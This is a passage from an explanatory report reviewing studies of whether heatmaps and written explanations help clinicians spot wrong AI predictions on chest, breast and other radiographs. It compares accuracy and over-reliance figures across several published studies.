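| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to a baseline accuracy of 73.0% without AI. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost with the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not a significant difference. A useful effect is still possible, since the interval's upper limit of 7.2 points would be nearly two thirds of the loss.

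According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations in this study explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians therefore had a fair chance to notice the problem, but their accuracy still fell.

### When a good explanation misleads

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) help explain when a heatmap is likely to be useful. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to assess 80 chest radiographs each, with AI advice that was correct 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation or with both. Three radiologists had rated, from 1 to 7, how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct.

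| | AI advice wrong | AI advice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation rated low | "Revealing": helps readers spot the error | "Confusing": makes readers doubt good advice |
| Explanation rated high | "Misleading": persuades readers to accept the error | "Convincing": supports good advice |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, and poor explanations helped readers reject it. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air spaces of the lung, and highly rated explanations led readers to agree. An explanation can be clinically correct even when the diagnosis is wrong, for instance when it points to a real abnormality that the AI has misnamed, as in the wrong-class errors on VinDr-CXR.

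Heatmaps therefore protect readers only if bad maps tend to accompany bad predictions. Kayser and colleagues chose their cases to include a wide range of explanation ratings, so their study can't show how often this happens in practice. The enrichment results suggest that maps for wrong flags look about as plausible as maps for correct ones, at least as measured by heat on the chest.

Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance on the AI, and adding saliency maps reduced it. The combination was the most useful explanation in the study, so a heatmap may be more useful as a check on persuasive text than on its own.

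### Evidence that heatmaps reduce over-reliance

A more favourable result comes from mammography. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in *European Radiology* led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, first unaided, then with AI recommendations, then with both recommendations and Grad-CAM maps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on a suspicion scale. When readers saw a shifted recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without the maps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them.

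This is a large reduction, but the way the researchers created the errors probably made the heatmaps look more useful. They altered the recommendation after the network had produced it, so if the heatmap still came from the original output, it would often have contradicted the false advice. When a network itself makes a mistake, its prediction and heatmap come from the same evidence, so they are less likely to conflict. The heatmap phase also always came last, when readers had already seen the same examinations twice, though at least a month separated the sessions.

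Smaller studies have found little evidence that explanations protect radiologists from trusting wrong predictions. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 chest X-ray predictions, half of them false positives. They saw each prediction once with three standard saliency methods and once with a counterfactual explanation, which changes the image to show what would alter the prediction. For false positives, average confidence differed by only 0.04 on a five-point scale between the two conditions, and the researchers worried about overconfidence in the model. The study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether the saliency maps were better than no explanation.

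*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students. Half the participants trusted false AI diagnoses, and heatmaps led to more false diagnoses than any other type of explanation. But the AI was wrong in only one case for each type, so the heatmap case may just have been harder. Participants also rated heatmaps less understandable than no explanation (2.73 against 3.24 out of 5).

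In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians were much less accurate on chest X-rays that the AI got wrong, and the drop was about the same with saliency maps, with AI predictions alone and with no AI. Those cases may have been difficult for everyone. When the AI was correct, radiologists reached 50% accuracy with saliency maps and 60% with the prediction alone, so the maps may have made correct predictions less useful to them.

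Studies of other body parts found similar results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed heatmaps and then AI diagnoses to 94 radiographers and students reading X-rays of the arm and hand. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

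Individual readers sometimes notice problems that averages don't show. One of the two radiologists in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* concluded from the explanations that the model was using a chest tube, not the correct area, to predict pneumothorax. That radiologist could compare 240 predictions, which makes a repeated mistake easier to recognise than it would be for a doctor with one patient's heatmap.
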